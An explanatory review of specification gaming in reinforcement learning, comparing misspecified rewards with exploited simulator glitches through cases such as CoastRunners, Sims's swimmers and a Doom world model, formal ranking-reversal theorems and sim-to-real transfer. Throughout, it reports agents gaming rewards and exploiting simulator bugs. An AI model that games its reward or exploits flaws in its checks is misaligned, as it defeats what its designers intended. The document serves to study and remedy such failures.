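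Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had stored. The reward got the agent out of the starting room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the first town, where combinations of animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing "new" screens. There were at least three possible ways to fix this.

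Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Removing the animations would presumably have worked too. Letting the agent detect flowers without seeing their exact shapes might also have worked, although Dharna and colleagues warn that it could then have looked for some other kind of novelty. The cause is clear even though there were several possible remedies. The flowers moved as the game's makers intended, and Whidden's measure wrongly counted their movement as exploration.

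In CoastRunners, too, OpenAI could have changed either the objective, by rewarding progress around the course, or the environment, by using a course without a lagoon. Dharna and colleagues are right that the exploit depended on the layout, but the effect of any objective depends on the environment. Without the lagoon, this agent might have raced, but the score would still have rewarded hitting targets, and another course might have had another good place to circle.

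One way to tell whether the objective was misspecified is to ask which repair brings the experiment closer to what its designer intended. OpenAI wanted a boat that raced, so rewarding progress fixes the mistake. For Sims's swimmers, correcting the arithmetic removes the free energy and leaves the objective unchanged. Sims could have penalised twitching instead, but he had nothing against twitching itself. In accurately simulated water the penalty would be unnecessary, and it might even eliminate a good swimmer that happened to make small, quick movements.

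This version of the test still doesn't settle every case. If Baker and colleagues had pictured an enclosed playground, the missing walls were a mistake in the environment, but if they had pictured an open field, they needed a rule about how far a hider could go. They may also not have thought about the edge at all.

### Carbon atoms on a single point

The carbon case is harder to classify because it has no separate environment. William Punch's search was meant to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. It proposed positions for the atoms and used the energy calculated by the physicists' model as the fitness. Nothing moved, and no other program determined what happened next.

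When the search put every atom at the same point, the physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled this out. Punch's team had the better case, because the search could only look for positions with low energy according to the model, and it had found some with very low energy.

Lehman and colleagues don't name the model. One standard formula, the Buckingham potential, shows how a well-tested model can have this flaw. It gives the energy of two atoms at distance $r$ as

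$$E(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that researchers choose to match measurements. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances the formula can be quite accurate. But as $r$ approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at $A$ while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Real atoms don't do this.

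People can use such a formula for years without trouble because, with realistic constants, a high energy barrier separates ordinary distances from the false minimum at zero. A simulation that moves atoms gradually will rarely cross that barrier, but an evolutionary search can jump over it by changing a coordinate at random. If Punch's model had a similar shape, this would explain how it passed the physicists' checks and then failed.

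The remedy test is inconclusive here because the model was also the fitness function. When the physicists added a rule against overlapping atoms, they corrected the physics and changed the reward at the same time.

Lehman and colleagues tell the story alongside two others. In one, evolution produced an optical system that outperformed earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In the other, researchers used a search to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its answers scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that no one with experience would accept. Lehman and colleagues conclude from all three stories that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts take for granted.

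Only the 20-metre lens is a clear case of someone failing to say what they wanted, because nobody wants a lens that size. The simulation with the carbon atoms lacked a physical fact, that atoms can't share a point. The piles of rock are somewhere in between, since they might really produce the right echoes but are very unlikely to exist.

The classification is also inconsistent. In Feldt's experiment, too, a physical calculation supplied the score and went wrong at an extreme value, yet Lehman and colleagues list that case under unintended debugging. The two cases probably belong together. The physicists chose badly if their objective was "a low number from this formula", but if it was "low energy", they chose well and their model was wrong. The second description is more natural, because they were looking for a structure that could exist. The second exploit, which appeared after the repair,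 also suggests that the problem was in the model rather than in what the physicists wanted.

### Whether the broad view explains too much

A critic could object that the broad view turns every failure into a specification failure. When a behaviour scores well but disappoints its designer, the broad view counts whatever made it score well as part of the specification. One can therefore call the task misspecified before knowing anything about the case. For example, the score of the circuit that worked as a radio depended on signals from nearby computers, so the broad view would have to count those computers as part of the task specification, although no one had specified anything about them.

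The broad view does exclude some failures, so the objection goes a little too far. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, so an agent that never learns to score well has a different problem. This distinction matters because the physicists first blamed the search.

Defenders of the broad view can also reply that designers have to get the whole task right. The optimiser responds to both the objective and the environment, and a sound objective doesn't make up for a broken simulator. Anyone who relied on Feldt's early brake controllers would have been in danger, however carefully he had chosen the penalties.

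That is a good reason to take glitches seriously, but it doesn't make them the same as bad objectives. Training needs both a sound objective and a sound simulator, and when it goes wrong, researchers still have to find out which one failed.

The difference matters in practice because engineers can check a simulator against facts that don't depend on what the designer wants. Sims could compare the simulated water with real water, or check whether creatures were gaining energy from nowhere. Bista recommends automatic checks of this kind, such as confirming that a drone's battery never exceeds full charge and that a network never serves more users than it has. Such checks would not have shown that OpenAI's boat was supposed to race, because that depended on what OpenAI wanted.

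Old video games are less clear-cut, because the standard for correct behaviour is what the programmers intended. Even someone who worked on the arcade original of Q\*bert couldn't say for certain what was intended in the Atari version.

The broad view is more useful when one remedy works for faults in both the physics and the reward. Krakovna and colleagues discuss learning the reward from human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise a good result than to define one. Someone watching Code Bullet's walker would reject the slide without knowing whether the physics or the reward was at fault. Feedback would help less with Feldt's aircraft, because if the simulated plane seemed to stop smoothly, a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the recorded force was wrong.

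### When an exploit is a legitimate solution

Whether an exploit is a failure depends on what the researchers are trying to do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, the aim is to find out how well an algorithm can achieve a given objective. In that context they call it "unimportant" whether the agent used a loophole, and even regard the exploit as a good sign. On this view, the Q\*bert agent succeeded because it got a high score, which was its task.

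"Unimportant" is too strong, though, because a benchmark is useful only if its scores reflect how good the algorithms are. In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' three Q\*bert runs with the same algorithm, the highest average score by far came from exploiting the bug. Ranking algorithms by their best run would partly measure which one happened to find it. The bug therefore made the researchers' comparison less reliable, even though the agent did what it was trained to do.

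Surprise does not reliably distinguish an exploit from a good solution. According to David Silver's account in Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo's Move 37 shocked Go players so much that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, and players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution.

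The difference is clear in extreme cases, however. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win under the rules of Go, and Move 37 helped it do that, so nobody had to revise the objective or repair the game afterwards.

A simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips is closer to the middle. Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many different ways of moving as possible, and classified each by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with both feet off the ground nearly all the time. Then they removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the body drops too low, to see what would happen. The robot fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

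Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploit of a weak environment. But Batra and colleagues had removed the limit on purpose, and they got a kind of movement they had thought impossible. That looks like a success for their experiment, though the same movement would be a failure for a team trying to build a robot that walks.

### What a glitch case is evidence for

On both views, Sims's swimmers are good evidence that optimisers find flaws nobody has noticed. Sims had written the simulator and still didn't know that fast twitching would produce free energy.

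Exploited simulator glitches are evidence that people make mistakes when they set up a task, including in the parts they don't think about. Someone who defines misspecification broadly will include these mistakes, while someone who defines it narrowly will call them simulator faults. Both should make the same predictions, including more exploits when designers rely on more untested assumptions.

But the swimmers are not evidence that people write bad objectives. Sims's objective was fine on the narrow view, and even on the broad view the misspecified part was the simulated water. Showing that people struggle to say what they want requires cases like the boat race, the Lego block or the creatures that fell over. The carbon atoms are a poor example of this, since they count only if one treats the formula as the physicists' goal.

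This mistake is easy to make when arguing from the length of a list. Someone can collect cases using the broad meaning of "misspecified" and then conclude that people can't put their goals into words, which requires the narrow meaning. That conclusion may well be true, and plenty of cases on the list support it without involving a glitch, but the glitches don't add to that support.

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether researchers could build agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. The information such an agent would need depends on the fault. A swimmer could learn from physics that water doesn't supply free energy, which it would need to learn to reject the twitching. Physics wouldn't be enough to stop the boat from circling the lagoon, because the boat would need to learn that OpenAI wanted it to race.

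## A wrong simulator and a wrong reward compared mathematically

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task separates the rules of the world from the reward. A simulator bug changes the rules, while a badly chosen objective changes the reward. Researchers can therefore define the two faults exactly and prove results about them, some of which hold for only one of the two.

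### The value of a policy

The comparison uses a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The transition model $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function $R$ gives the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the one from the shaping formula, but here it is always below 1.

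The value $J$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_T^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $F_T^{\pi}(s,a)$ is a visit count, which measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the world follows $T$, with later visits counting for less. A policy can get the wrong value from a physics bug, which changes only the visit counts, or from a badly chosen reward, which changes only $R$.

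### Two kinds of reversed ranking

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define the two failures in parallel. In both, two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ change places in a ranking. For reward hacking they use a 2022 definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which compares two rewards, $R$ and $R'$, in the same world:

$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

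Model exploitation compares two transition models, $T$ and $T'$, under the same reward:

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Take a figure like Code Bullet's walker, with invented numbers, and let the reward be metres travelled.

| | Walking | Sliding on clipped legs | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 10 | 0 | Walking |
| Simulator | 10 | 50 | Sliding |

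The reward is metres travelled in both rows, but the ranking reverses because the figure moves in the simulator when it would not in reality. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the game's rules stayed the same, and racing and circling ranked differently depending on whether one counted progress or points.

An error matters here only if it reverses the ranking of two behaviours. If the simulator's only error were to double every distance, every measurement would be wrong, but walking would still score higher than sliding. Walking would also score higher if the sliding bug were still present but credited sliding with only 8 metres.

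### Recasting a glitch as a bad reward

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 3, that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Let $T$ be the real world, $\pi$ the policy that is really better, and $\pi'$ the one that the simulator favours. They construct a new reward from the difference between the two policies' visit counts in the real world:

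$$R' = F_T^{\pi'} - F_T^{\pi}.$$

This reward is positive for whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$, and negative for whatever it does less often. $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under this reward by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always above zero. $\pi$ still scores higher under the original reward in the real world, so the two rewards rank the policies differently.

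Suppose the walker's trial lasts ten steps, with no discounting. In reality, the walking policy spends all ten steps upright, and the sliding policy spends all ten on the ground. The new reward is then +10 for each step on the ground and −10 for each step upright. Sliding earns a total of 100 and walking earns −100, so the new reward reverses their ranking without changing the physics.

In the recast version, the designer's reward of metres travelled is the correct one, and the faulty reward is one that nobody wrote or trained on. The construction also starts from the exploit, since it requires knowing which two policies changed places. The result therefore doesn't support the view that every glitch exposes a misspecified objective.

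The formula for $R'$ doesn't use the simulator. It would work just as well for two policies that the simulator ranked correctly, as long as one was really better than the other. The proposition therefore rests on the fact that some perverse reward can reverse any real difference between policies, so we can learn little about glitches from it.

The converse fails, as their Counterexample 1 shows. In it, a robot can press a red or a green button at every step. One reward gives a point for red and the other a point for green. Always pressing red is the best policy under the first reward and the worst under the second, and the opposite is true of always pressing green, so this is reward hacking. No error in the simulated world could produce the same reversal, because both policies ignore their surroundings and the reward depends only on which button the robot presses.

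### Why some ranking is always wrong

A designer might hope for a simulator that is imperfect but never reverses a ranking. Theorem 1 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* rules this out for large sets of policies. It applies to any two ways of valuing policies, $J_1$ and $J_2$, whether they differ in the reward or in the transition model. Some pair of policies must change places if three conditions hold:

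- Neither $J_1$ nor $J_2$ gives every policy the same value.
- They don't rank all the policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning a region in which one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are like the heights of two landscapes over the same map, where each point on the map is a policy. If their uphill directions differ at some point, a small step from there can raise one and lower the other. For example, if uphill is $(1,0)$ for $J_1$ and $(1,1)$ for $J_2$, a small step in the direction $(1,-2)$ raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$. $J_1$ and $J_2$ therefore rank the policies at the two ends of that step in opposite orders.

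The only way to avoid this is for the gradients of the two return functions to point in the same direction throughout the region. Most of the proof shows that the two functions would then rank all policies identically. This follows because $J$ is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and agreement between such functions in a small region extends to all policies.

Discarding bad policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best possible value. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the reversal. The two policies in the proof are very close together, and their values may differ by a billionth. The theorem applies both to an excellent simulator and to one that creates energy from nothing, so a designer can't use it to decide which to worry about.

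For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward there is a second reward that ranks the list differently without reversing any pair, by making some policies tied. The 2026 paper adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Transition models have no such guarantee.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues use three policies in a world with two states to show that a theorem about rewards doesn't carry over to simulators. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states. The third policy ranks in the middle under every possible transition model, so no simulator can rank the three differently from reality. Exploitation is therefore impossible in this example, although they describe the lack of a guarantee as unfortunate. The example doesn't show that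 short lists of policies are dangerous.

### The safe horizon

The same paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ to exclude small reversals. A reversal counts only if $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model and loses by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other. Walking beats sliding by 10 in reality and loses by 40 in the simulator, so that reversal counts for any tolerance below 10.

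The paper measures a simulator's error by total variation distance. For a given state and action, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two models give to each next state. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they share no possible next state. The error $\delta$ is the largest such distance over all states and actions.

Theorem 2 requires finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible if

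$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also the highest value a policy could have. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. $H$ is the safe horizon.

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives a safe horizon of 11, and $\delta = 0.0001$ gives 101. Making the simulator a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about ten times as far ahead.

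The proof starts from a known limit on how much a wrong transition model can change the value of one policy. Writing $h$ for the effective horizon, the limit is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If a reversal is larger than $\varepsilon$ in both models, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so $B$ must be greater than $\varepsilon$. The safe horizon is the value of $h$ at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$. For example, with $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $B = 11 - 11/1.1 = 1$.

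This bound is the best possible using only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because a simple example reaches it exactly. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a pit, after which it earns nothing. In one model, the left-hand path is safe and the right-hand path leads into the pit with probability $\delta$ at each step. The other model swaps the paths. With a horizon of 11 and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe path is worth 11 points and the risky path about 10, so the better path in one model is the worse path in the other.

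### What one glitch state does to the guarantee

Since $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, a simulator that is perfect in 999,999 states and completely wrong in one has $\delta = 1$. The safe horizon is then only $1 + \varepsilon$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the horizon is 2, which means $\gamma = 0.5$. A reward on the tenth step then counts for about a five-hundredth of a reward on the first, which is too little to train a useful walker.

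Many of the glitch cases look like this. Code Bullet's simulator may have been quite accurate until the legs overlapped, but training led the figure to that state, so a low average error would have provided little assurance.

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two predictions are. If the real world and the simulator are both deterministic, a simulated foot that lands a micrometre from its true position gives a distance of 1, and so does one that lands a kilometre away. An ordinary physics engine could therefore have $\delta = 1$ without any glitch. Dividing positions into a coarse grid would remove most of the tiny errors, but a large error such as the slide would remain.

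A failed guarantee doesn't prove that anything will go wrong, however. The bad state may be hard to reach, or offer no advantage. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use a measure that takes this into account. With $\hat J$ for the value in the simulator, they write the error for one policy as

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\hat b^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

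The term $\hat b^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much the simulator's mistake at one state and action changes the policy's value, and $d^{\pi}$ gives more weight to states that the policy visits more often in reality. Errors that change both policies' values equally cancel in a comparison. In the walking example, the simulator is right about walking but overestimates sliding by 50, which reverses the ranking because the real gap is only 10. If it overestimated both by 50, walking would still rank higher.

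The drawback is that $d^{\pi}$ depends on the policy. Nobody knows before training which states the final policy will visit, and therefore which simulator errors will matter.

### An agent trained inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tested their Doom agents both in a learned simulator and in the game it imitated. In the game, monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The simulator's networks learned from recordings of 10,000 games of random play. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

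One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. These predictions could replace the game, so an evolutionary search could train a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, using only the predictions.

The exploits mentioned earlier, in which the monsters never fired or a forming fireball vanished, come from Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments. In those experiments, the controller received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which made errors easier to exploit. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

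They made the learned game harder to exploit by adding randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next pictures, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulator samples from that range. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
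| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

Eight of the ten pairs of trained agents reverse their order between the two columns. Someone who chose the agent with the highest score in the learned game would have picked the one that did worst in the real game, slightly worse than random play. The formal definition compares two policies in the *same* simulator, but each temperature makes a different version of the game, so this comparison doesn't quite test the definition.

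The row for 0.10 probably shows a simulator that gave training nothing to select for, although it looks like the most extreme exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at this temperature the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have survived. In the terms of Theorem 1, this simulator gives nearly every policy the same value. If the values were exactly equal, the simulator could not reverse a ranking, so it would be useless without being exploitable. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the agent's own movements caused them.

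At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less well. Adjusting the temperature is therefore useful, but finding the best value required tests in the real game, which the learned game was supposed to replace.

### Newer learned simulators

Several recent learned simulators predict video of a robot from the actions it takes. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows one predicting a successful grasp when the real robot missed, and gives two reasons why such errors grow. First, the simulator bases each prediction on its own earlier ones, so small mistakes build up. Second, training changes the policy until it acts in ways that the simulator's data didn't cover.

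The method starts some of the imagined attempts near the critical moment of a task, such as just before a grasp, so that the simulator has less to predict. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it raised the average success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method that treated the learned simulator's predictions as accurate reached 50.9 percent and made no difference on the longest tasks.

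The gain on long tasks fits the idea behind the safe horizon, although Jiang and colleagues also improved the video model and retrained it as the policy changed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why a planner's predicted and actual rewards stayed close when it swung up a jointed pendulum. The planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

Another approach is to change the reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each stretch of predicted video is, giving a score $H$ between 0 and 1. They then replaced the reward $R$ with

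$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a success in a completely unreliable stretch earns 0.7 instead of 1. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7 to 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for their simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' method. The original reward had nothing wrong with it. The adjustment compensates for errors in the simulated world, so the fact that changing a reward helps doesn't show that the reward was the problem.

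*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) corrects the transition model instead. In its example maze, the learned simulator lets an agent clip through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit. The same person may reject the shortcut if asked which route looks physically realistic. Whether human feedback can deal with both kinds of fault, as Krakovna and colleagues hope, therefore depends on what people are asked.

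The method directs these questions to places where several versions of the simulator disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice the errors. Trained on such answers alone, the network needed about a million of them to match or beat what it learned from a thousand observed moves.

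Training can also make the policy worse without raising its simulated score. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies in each of two standard tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, and then ranked them with a learned simulator. The simulator correctly ordered about 98 percent of the pairs of cheetah policies and 90 percent of the pairs of walker policies. But these policies had learned in the original environment, so they had never had a chance to exploit the learned simulator.

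Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies from each task further in the learned simulator. One cheetah policy's score in the original environment fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the learned simulator rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. But on average the simulated scores fell too, so Ariq and Ahmad didn't find the usual pattern of a rising simulated score and a falling real one. This is weak evidence that the simulator was hard to exploit, because the training lowered the average score it was supposed to raise and so wasn't a strong search for exploits.

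Learned simulators can also mislead researchers who use them only to compare finished policies. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline simulators tended to show failed grasps as successes. The fitted line relating predicted to true success rates was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed almost 9 percent of the time. Because the line slopes upward, this bias alone would not reverse a ranking, but errors that affect some policies more than others could.

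Running a simulator with less compute can produce errors of that kind. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) compared simulated and real success rates for three robot policies on 17 tasks. With a standard video simulator, the correlation was 0.51 when the simulator refined each prediction in ten steps and 0.21 when it used two. A version trained to make its internal representation easier to predict had a correlation of 0.67 with two steps.

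A hand-written simulator isn't necessarily the safer choice. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one robot policy in a learned video simulator and another in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot. On the real robot, the policy from the learned simulator did better on three of four tasks. It put an eggplant in a yellow basket 78 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the SIMPLER policy, but closed a drawer only 62 percent of the time, compared with 74. The two policies were also trained with different rewards. In SIMPLER, complete successes were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit, whereas in the learned simulator a vision-language model judged only whether the robot had finished the task. Because both the transition model and the reward differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the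 difference in results.

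## What happens to simulator exploits on physical machines

There is a good case that simulator glitches don't matter much outside simulation. Cheney's soft robots drifted along because the simulated floor pushed back harder than a real floor would. If someone built one of those robots, it would barely move, and its builders would see at once that the simulator was wrong, fix it, and start again. On this view, a glitch wastes engineering time but never gets into a finished product, because the physical world has no bugs to exploit.

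The argument holds for free energy, which exists only in software. But it rests on the assumptions that the failure will be obvious on a real machine and that somebody will see it in a test where it does no harm. Feldt's early brake controllers are a problem for the second assumption. They got perfect scores by overflowing the force calculation, and the first physical test of one could have snapped a cable or injured a pilot. Roboticists have tested the first assumption directly.

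### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on a physical machine. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that programs which worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail completely on real ones. Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this claim on one small robot in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

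The robot, a Khepera, was a cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. Jakobi and colleagues measured how its sensors and motors behaved and fitted a simulator to the measurements. They then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot in two tasks: moving quickly around an arena without hitting anything, and driving towards a desk lamp. They copied the networks onto the real robot and compared its behaviour with the simulated robot's.

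Real sensor readings vary randomly, so the simulator could add random errors, or noise. Some runs had no noise, some had as much as the researchers had measured on the real robot, and some had twice that. The researchers did five runs for each task and noise level, and scored each result out of ten for how closely reality matched the simulation.

| Average match out of 10 | No noise | Measured noise | Doubled noise |
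|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and come from few runs, but the measured level of noise gave the best results in both tasks. Jakobi and colleagues always saw some resemblance between the real and simulated behaviour, and they concluded that the match is a matter of degree. This weighs against the claim that exploits fail immediately.

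One network evolved in a simulation without noise, where the robot reacted identically every time it met a similar situation. It always turned exactly ninety degrees, which took it round the room indefinitely and earned a high score. The network ignored one side of the robot, but this did no harm on that exact route. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it couldn't settle into the circuit and ended up hitting things. It still moved in a broadly similar way, so someone who watched it for only a few seconds might have missed the problem.

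Another network relied on the extra noise that was supposed to blur the simulator's faults. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor controlled the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were only just lit, and their readings were too weak to drive both wheels forward. In the simulator with doubled noise, random errors regularly raised both readings at once, and the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed into the wall behind it.

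These results come from the Khepera, which Jakobi and colleagues say was probably far simpler to simulate than many other robots. They expected their approach to become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

### Why the search makes errors worse

Even if a simulator overrates some policies and underrates others by the same amount on average, the policy that a search selects will tend to be overrated. The search picks the policy with the highest simulated score, and overrated policies are more likely to have that score.

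Imagine 1,000 policies that would all score exactly 10 in reality. The simulator adds an independent random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The average simulated score is still 10, but the highest is typically about 13.2. With a million policies it is about 14.9. The larger search reports a better result although no policy has improved. (Similar policies usually share some of their errors, so real inflation should grow more slowly than this.)

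Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. They describe a simulator by its physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, whose true values nobody knows exactly. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of a policy with settings $\theta$ under physics $\xi$. The designer draws $n$ versions of the physics at random and trains on the average score across them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The bias is

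$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the score the designer sees after training, averaged over random draws of the physics. The second is the highest average score any policy could get over all possible versions of the physics. The first can't be smaller, because the best policy's average score across random draws equals its true score, and in any one draw the search picks a different policy only if that policy scores higher.

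Their example is a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The passenger doesn't know which planet it is, wants to go up as little as possible, and can choose only how far to extend the spring. The height reached is

$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg},$$

where $\theta$ is the chosen extension, $m$ is the mass, and the stiffness $k$, the spring's initial extension $x$ and the gravity $g$ depend on the planet. If the designer samples only Mars, the search sets $\theta$ equal to the Martian $x$ and predicts a height of exactly zero. That setting is wrong on Venus, and no single setting gives zero on both, so the prediction is too good. With 30 random draws the bias was still about 0.91 metres, though it shrank as the number of draws grew. A policy chosen this way can't really do better than the best possible one, so on average its result will fall short of the prediction by at least this much.

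Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's figures had solved both tasks there. On the real plate they succeeded in only two trials, though each policy had 40, and on the real cart they failed in all ten. Policies trained on many versions of the physics succeeded in most trials.

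Muratore and colleagues suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failures with the plate, and none of these failures involved a dramatic bug. The trials lasted four seconds with the ball and eight with the pole, so the failures were quick and obvious, which is consistent with the argument for not worrying. But that argument understates the harm, because a policy that exploits modelling errors can also damage the robot.

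### Remedies, and the faults they miss

Adding noise to the simulated sensors and motors is the oldest standard remedy. It stops a policy from relying on exact repetition, as the policy that turned ninety degrees did. The light-seeking robot shows that the amount of noise has to be about right.

Domain randomisation goes further and varies the simulated world itself. The training program draws new masses, friction coefficients or delays from a chosen range, and the policy has to score well across all of them. A behaviour that works at only one value of friction therefore scores lower overall than one that works at many. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) says the idea predates deep learning, and that recent methods differ mainly in changing the simulator's parameters directly. It also says that researchers rarely discuss the details of their randomisation, although those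 details are crucial.

In a well-known early success with neural networks, Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector for robot grasping on many variants of a simulated scene, then used it in the real world. Other teams randomised the simulator's physics, and some of their policies also worked on real robots without any real-world training data.

The algorithm that Muratore and colleagues propose adds a check for overfitting:

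1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of random simulators.
2. It trains several copies of the candidate further, each on a fresh set.
3. It compares each copy with the candidate on the copy's own set. A large gap means that the candidate fits its original simulators too closely.
4. If the estimated gap is above a chosen limit, it draws more simulators and repeats the process.

This takes a lot of computing because every round requires training several policies that nobody will use. A simpler randomised method without the check also transferred to the real machines in most trials, so the hardware results are better evidence for randomising than for the check.

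Randomising also has some theoretical support. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for a finite or suitably smooth class of simulators, the loss in the real environment grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. In the safe-horizon result, by contrast, longer tasks weakened the guarantee. One likely reason for the difference is that a policy with memory can use the early steps of a long task to identify which version of the physics it is in, but this helps only if the real physics resembles one of the versions it trained on.

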